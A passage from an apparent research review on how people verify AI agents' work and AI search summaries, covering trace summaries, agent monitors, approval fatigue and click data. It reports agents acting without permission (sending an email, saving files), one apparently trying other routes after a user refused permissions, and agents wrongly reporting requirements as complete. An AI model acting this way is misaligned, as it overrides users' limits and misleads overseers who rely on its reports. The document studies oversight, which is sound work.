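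In six of the 12 attempts, Magentic-UI estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's site requires residents to tick a box.

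Some of these choices have no right answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest or the weekend price. Participants liked the agent asking questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every small choice would burden users too much.

### Three ways to summarise the work

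Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries for the second study. One, a flowchart, showed the main actions as boxes joined in order. Another, the citation design, was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third, the specification, listed the requirements for the result, with a tick beside each completed one, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

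For the aquarium task, a flowchart could show that the agent opened the ticket page, collected the prices and calculated the saving. A citation summary could link each price to a screenshot. A specification could state the agent's assumption that the family were not Washington residents, which the user might not have thought to check.

The researchers made the summaries by hand. Participants judged three finished tasks with each design, two with wrong results and one with a correct result. Eight of the participants had also taken part in the first study. The counts in the first row are calculated from the published percentages.

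| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right results judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own tasks, so the specification may have done best because the errors in its tasks were easier to find. The participants' explanations are more informative than this comparison. When they accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of steps without showing how well the agent carried them out. But some participants found the specification hard to follow without the process, and they went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other two designs.

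### Faster checks that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full trace, so that clicking one highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Green ticks, yellow question marks and red crosses showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight results, half of which were wrong. They used the new design for four and a copy of the existing trace for the other four.

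The researchers measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the scores and corrects for small samples:

g = correction × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

Participants' confidence in the wrong results they accepted averaged 4.82 and 3.64 out of 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.34. The gap is 0.88 standard deviations, or 0.85 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

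| | Existing trace | New design | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when the user found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the user accepted a wrong result | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (about 0 to 1.88) |

The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong results with each design. They therefore caught no more errors with the new design, and were slightly more accurate with it because they rejected two fewer right results. The time saving applies only to errors that participants found, and its confidence interval includes zero.

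The rise in misplaced confidence is the most worrying result, although its size is very uncertain. The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, and a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a tick. A separate system that checked the requirements against the web pages might mislead people less. The study may have understated the benefit of the new design, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves.

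A better layout can help people find information in the trace. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people factual questions about agents' work, such as how an agent had spent its time. With a clearer display, participants took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. But the researchers told participants where to look, whereas someone checking the aquarium answer would first have to think of asking about residency.

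### Letting users change the plan

Users could also correct an agent before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the study examined what happened when users took part in either stage.

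In a study by He and colleagues, taking part in the agent's work helped people repair poor plans and fix mistakes during execution, which improved the results. It did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and on some tasks it made the plan worse. The researchers therefore recommend adapting the amount of involvement to the task and the user.

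Users who approve a plan also can't settle questions that arise later. A plan to find the aquarium's prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes would look right, because the agent finds out only while working that it can't find the child's price. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

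### Finding the choices an agent did not mention

Another AI system could read the whole record and alert the user to important choices. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, published a benchmark for such monitors in October, called AgentMonBench. It covers software work and has three sets of 100 cases:

- **SpecGAP** removes several conditions from a task's instructions, 484 in total, but leaves the finished program unchanged. The monitor has to find behaviour that the instructions no longer specify, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
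- **SilentSwap** keeps the instructions and makes five changes to each program that its existing tests don't detect. One change might make a program accept answers with a similar meaning when the instructions require an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees only the record before the objection and has to identify the choice that caused it, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

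Human reviewers checked the answer key and reached final agreement on 92% to 94% of items in each set. The researchers then tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They also tested a method that sorts the record into linked groups of requests, actions and results before the monitor reads it. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| What the monitor had to do | Original record | Sorted record |
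|---|---|---|
| Find missing requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
| Explain changed behaviour (SilentSwap) | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the choice the user objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |

For three of the eight models, the average share of FeedbackTrace cases in which the monitor found a key piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest records to 42% for the longest. Users most need help with long tasks, so a monitor of this kind could not yet replace their own checks.

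Sun and colleagues also added their monitor to OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one, it was unclear from the instructions which of two measures of success mattered more, and Codex asked the user only when it had the monitor. In another, the monitor found that test data had leaked into training and produced a false improvement. The researchers selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the monitor would help.

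FeedbackTrace can include only choices that a user eventually noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to find. The benchmark also doesn't test whether people would act on a monitor's warnings. A monitor that flagged 20 minor choices for every important one could overload users as much as the original trace.

### Checks that miss the fault

People may check an agent's work and still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users, some of whom realised only afterwards that they had accepted an answer without evaluating it. The researchers then gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden fault in the other two. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions.

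Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults (39%). On 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
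| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more in other ways. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code. In one task, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. The supplied example would not have exposed the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

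A reminder to check would have helped little in this study, since nearly everyone already checked. An interface might help more by stating which requirements the tests had not covered. Programmers with more knowledge also fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

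A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. The share of hidden faults that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the study's figure of 39% is not a general estimate of how many faults people catch.

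### Acting without asking

A user may object to what an agent does even when it does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files and send email. All ratings are out of 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
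| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. One acknowledged telling the agent to send the email but had still expected it to pause first. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file without telling them.

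Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without permission rather than that it made an error. They argue that students wanted to approve the email because it could not be unsent and another person would see it. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it.

The ratings don't fully separate regret from quality, because students also rated the email as the least successful task. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and their version of OpenClaw did not offer previews. Still, their preference for approving the email was much stronger than for any other task, and they gave the same reason in their comments.

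In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several of an agent's requests for permission. The agent then tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had tried to set.

### How often people approve

The students said they wanted to approve important actions, but people who receive many requests seldom refuse one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what it showed them. But users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39%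 doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often as they gain experience, according to an Anthropic study described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, but after roughly 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

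Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026) describes a "steady accumulation of trust" but adds that some users may just have changed a default setting they disliked. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with agents from the start.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar trend among people who review code submitted by agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code by another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65%.

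### Trust or inattention

Careful and careless users can both have a high approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the careless user stops only about one of the dangerous requests. To tell the two users apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

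In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence of inattention, because well-placed trust in the agent would not explain approving an obviously dangerous command. The decline also fits the cost-benefit account of checking, in which people check less as they come to expect fewer errors.

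The 13.6% may be too low for everyday work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the timing of the dangerous command. It published the figures to support a product change, an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

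*Habituation at the Gate* also suggests that inattention, not just well-placed trust, explains the approvals, because reviewers put less effort into their comments as they approved more. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may approve repeatedly just to keep working. Worry about the risks doesn't seem to prevent this. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), more than 60% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Those who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review, even after the researchers adjusted for agent use. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Some of them may have been relying on reviewing the code later, but that is too late to stop an agent from deleting a file or sending an email.

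Companies have responded by asking for approval less often. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Cursor, another programming tool, has a similar mode that interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats, according to Cursor's *Auto review*. People might read rare requests more carefully than frequent ones, but neither company's figures show whether they do.

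## Browsing data, field experiments and surveys

Records of web searches and logs of permission requests show what people did but not whether they trusted the system. Unlike most experiments, search records cover people looking for things they wanted to know. Researchers can ask about trust directly in surveys, but people may describe their own habits inaccurately.

### Clicks after an AI Overview

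The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, studied 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app that recorded the pages they visited. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports what they did next:

| Next action, as a share of visits to a results page | With an AI Overview | Without one |
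|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most other cases, people searched Google again or went to a site that was not among the results.

Pew did not see its participants' original results pages, so it repeated their searches in April and checked whether the next address each person had visited was among the new results. If a link had dropped off the page by then, a click on it counted as leaving for another site, so the true click rates were probably higher. Pew also collected no more than three sources from each overview. It counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for five seconds or more, even if they left to phone a pharmacist.

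The gap between 8% and 15% is a correlation, because Google chooses which searches get an overview. In Pew's data, overviews appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its site and will click through regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce might not click even without an overview. Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

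In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's general tendency to click. The difference remained. Their coefficients imply that the odds of a click were 47% lower with an overview for a simple two-word search, but only about 21% lower for a ten-word question. They could not adjust for what the person wanted, and they make no causal claim.

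### Hiding AI Overviews at random

Unlike Pew, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment, which they report in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and accepted only active web users whose only browser was Chrome on a desktop computer. The 1,065 participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

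The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the second group, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

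Agarwal and Sen revised their April draft in June, which changed the main results slightly. The first two rows below give the revised figures, and the other rows give figures from the April draft.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
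| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, Google offered no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 (not significantly different) |

When an overview appeared, it reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8% and made a search with no click 34.5% more likely. The draft reported 38% and 33%. In the last row, there was no overview for the extension to hide, and the two groups behaved alike, as expected. People searched about as often with overviews as without, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% either way.

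The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, and the effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google usually puts them. But Google chose the positions, so this doesn't prove that moving an overview down would restore the clicks. Even when the extension hid the overview, people clicked more in searches where Google had placed it lower on the page, which suggests that the searches themselves were different.

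Google has argued that the clicks that remain are of higher quality. If overviews mainly removed pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and people should have returned to the results less often. PPC Land reports that Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in time on the page, use of the back button or visits of under ten seconds. They could not see purchases, and Google may be judging quality by a different measure.

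The experiment also helps us judge Pew's comparison. In the draft's figures, people who used Google as usual made 0.63 clicks per search when no overview appeared and 0.38 when one did, which is 40% fewer. The randomised comparison gave a 38% reduction, so the simple correlation was close to the causal effect for these participants. Pew's drop from 15% to 8% is a 47% reduction, which may somewhat overstate the effect but is probably not far off.

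Paid volunteers at desktop computers may search differently from other people, and the experiment did not cover phones.

### Satisfaction with and without overviews

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search at about 4 out of 5 on average, whether or not the extension had hidden the overviews. Ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it were also almost the same, as was trust in AI-generated information. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews reduce visits to publishers' sites without measurably improving the user's experience.

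That describes the ratings fairly, but it doesn't show that overviews are useless. In an interview published as *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* (Seufert), Agarwal acknowledged that people might forget a small gain in convenience by the end of two weeks. The survey also didn't test whether people had found correct answers, so someone misled by an overview about St John's wort could be just as satisfied as someone who read a good leaflet.

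People in the AI Mode group were much less satisfied, by 1.14 points, so the survey could detect a large change. They made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches for people using Google as usual. These results are much weaker evidence, because many people in the group uninstalled the extension or bypassed it. Those who disliked AI Mode most were probably the most likely to leave, in which case the true drop in satisfaction was larger. The true effect on clicks could be larger or smaller than measured. The extension also forced AI Mode on people for every search, even when they only wanted to reach a particular site, so the ratings are weak evidence of how satisfied people are when they choose to use it.

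### Visits to Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, looked for the same effect in publishers' traffic. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but only began to do so in the European Union in 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers therefore compared traffic to about 500,000 English articles with traffic to their German versions, and did the same with French.

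| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Search traffic fell in both languages, so the researchers attribute only the extra English decline to AI Overviews:

effect = (English after ÷ English before) ÷ (German after ÷ German before) − 1

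This is 0.843 ÷ 0.892 − 1, or about −5.5%. The published estimates are declines of 5.45% with German Wikipedia as the comparison and 4.82% with French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million visits a month. The links in overviews did not make up for this loss, even though Wikipedia is one of the sites that overviews cite most often.

The estimate is much smaller than the 39.8% in the field experiment, mainly because it includes readers outside the United States and searches that produced no overview. If the whole decline came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by nearly 14% (5.45 ÷ 0.4).

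The method assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have changed by the same proportion, and the researchers had only five earlier months to check this. Their own test shows that the result would become uncertain if the two languages had drifted apart after May by more than about 40% of the largest change between them before May, which is a small margin. Such a drift could have happened if, for example, people in English-speaking countries took up chatbots faster in 2024. With Japanese as the comparison, the estimated loss was 16.5%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the language chosen. The main reason to believe the direction of the effect is that the randomised experiment found the same direction.

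### What a missing click means

Browsing data cannot show why someone who searches for sertraline and St John's wort reads the AI Overview and clicks nothing. The person may trust the answer, or doubt it and ask a pharmacist. They may also have been only mildly curious, given up, or found what they needed in the extract under an ordinary link.

Trust in the overview can explain only some of the searches that end without a click. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 73% of searches ended without a click when the overview was visible, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. On average, then, about three-quarters of the searches that ended without a click would have done so without the overview.

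Trust may not explain the remaining quarter either. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information on a five-point scale. According to the April draft, hiding overviews raised clicks by 0.27 per search among people who rated it 4 or 5 and by 0.19 among everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who did not particularly trust AI therefore also clicked less when an overview appeared. Comfort with using AI tools made a clearer difference (0.28 for more comfortable participants and 0.15 for less comfortable ones), so habit may matter as well as trust.

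Researchers can separate some of these explanations by questioning people at the time. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) recorded people's behaviour with a browser plug-in and asked them to rate each AI Overview on a five-point scale straight after the search. The ratings can distinguish satisfied readers from those who gave up, but researchers would need to ask another question to find out whether the satisfied readers believed the answer. A pop-up after every search may also make people read more carefully.

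### How many people say they trust AI answers

Levels of trust vary widely between surveys, partly because the questions and respondents differ. In August 2025 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Its *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports trust among those who had seen such summaries. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers six countries, where 54% of people said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week. For its *Digital News Report 2026*, summarised by Press Gazette, the institute asked about chatbots instead.

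| Survey | Who the figure covers | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2025 | US adults who had seen AI summaries | Information in the summaries | 53% had at least some trust, including 6% who had a lot |
| Reuters Institute, 2025 | People in six countries who had come across AI search answers | AI search answers | 50% trusted them |
| Reuters Institute, 2026 | All respondents worldwide | Answers from AI chatbots | 20% trusted them |

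The fall from 50% to 20% does not mean that trust collapsed in a year, because the 2026 figure covers a different product, chatbots rather than overviews, and includes people who never use chatbots and may have no reason to trust them. Pew's 53% includes people who reported only "some" trust, which could describe a person who checks every important answer. In the same survey, 46% had little or no trust in the summaries.

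Low trust does not stop people from reading AI summaries. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and asked whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% said they do, 30% said they don't and 10% were unsure. Because the question asked about "ever" reading summaries, the 60% counts someone who has read one the same as someone who reads ten a day.

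### Stated checking and recorded clicks

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of people who saw AI search answers said they consistently click through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never do. In the 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often click through. iMEdD Lab reports this as 4% of all respondents across 27 markets, because only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news. A Morning Consult survey of 2,208 American adults in May 2025 suggests less checking. Ten percent said they only ever refer to the AI summary when they search, and another 18% said they usually do but sometimes scroll further.

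Recorded clicks are far rarer than these answers suggest. If a third of people opened a source for half the overviews they saw, and nobody else did, one overview in six would lead to a click on a source. Pew recorded such a click for about one in 100. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen say that links inside overviews get about 8% of all clicks. If they mean clicks on pages with an overview, that is about three clicks for every 100 searches (0.08 × 0.37).

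Part of the gap may come from people overstating how often they check sources, because checking sounds responsible. A large gap could also arise because the survey counts people while the logs count searches. If one person makes ten searches a week and opens a source in five of them, and another makes 200 and opens no sources, then half of this pair can truthfully say that they often check, even though together they opened a source in only 2.4% of their searches. People may also remember the searches that mattered and forget the trivial ones, or count a click on an ordinary result below the overview as checking.

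People can check an AI answer without clicking on its sources. The Reuters Institute found that many people verify AI answers on health and politics through traditional sources, which could mean running a new search or visiting a familiar site. Pew's data would not count either as a click on the overview's sources. So although the low click rates agree with the experiments on citation links, in which most people left most links unopened, they don't prove that people accept important answers unchecked. To measure how much people exaggerate how often they check, researchers would need to survey the same people whose browsing they record and ask about particular searches.

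### Trust depends on the task

A general question about trust also can't show that one person may trust AI more in some ways than in others. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) developed a ten-item questionnaire and tested it on 934 adults. It measures people's confidence in what AI can do, their sense that AI is caring and socially capable, and the importance they place on explanations and sources. People with higher overall scores used AI more often.

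Only one of the ten items mentions particular tasks, such as counselling and emotional advice, and none mentions the consequences of a mistake. The evidence on how trust varies with the task and the stakes comes from 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school, which the researchers used to refine the questionnaire. Interviewees were generally more willing to rely on AI for drafting, entertainment and other work that they could easily redo, and more careful with news and specialist knowledge. One had few worries about accuracy in fictional stories but was much more sceptical of AI-written news about public affairs. Another used AI drafts for unimportant work and checked specialist answers against academic sources. A single trust score from either interviewee would not predict whether they would rely on AI for a given task.

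Interviews at one school can't show how common this pattern is, and a single researcher coded them. The Reuters Institute's finding about health and politics, from six other countries, is consistent with this pattern.

The questionnaire's three items on transparency also weaken it as a measure of trust. They ask whether people would trust AI more if, for example, it provided sources, so someone who distrusts AI now could agree strongly with all three and raise their overall score. When Lai and colleagues analysed the questionnaire's three parts together, people who scored higher on transparency used AI less often and for fewer purposes. These items may partly measure how much people want evidence that they feel they don't yet have.
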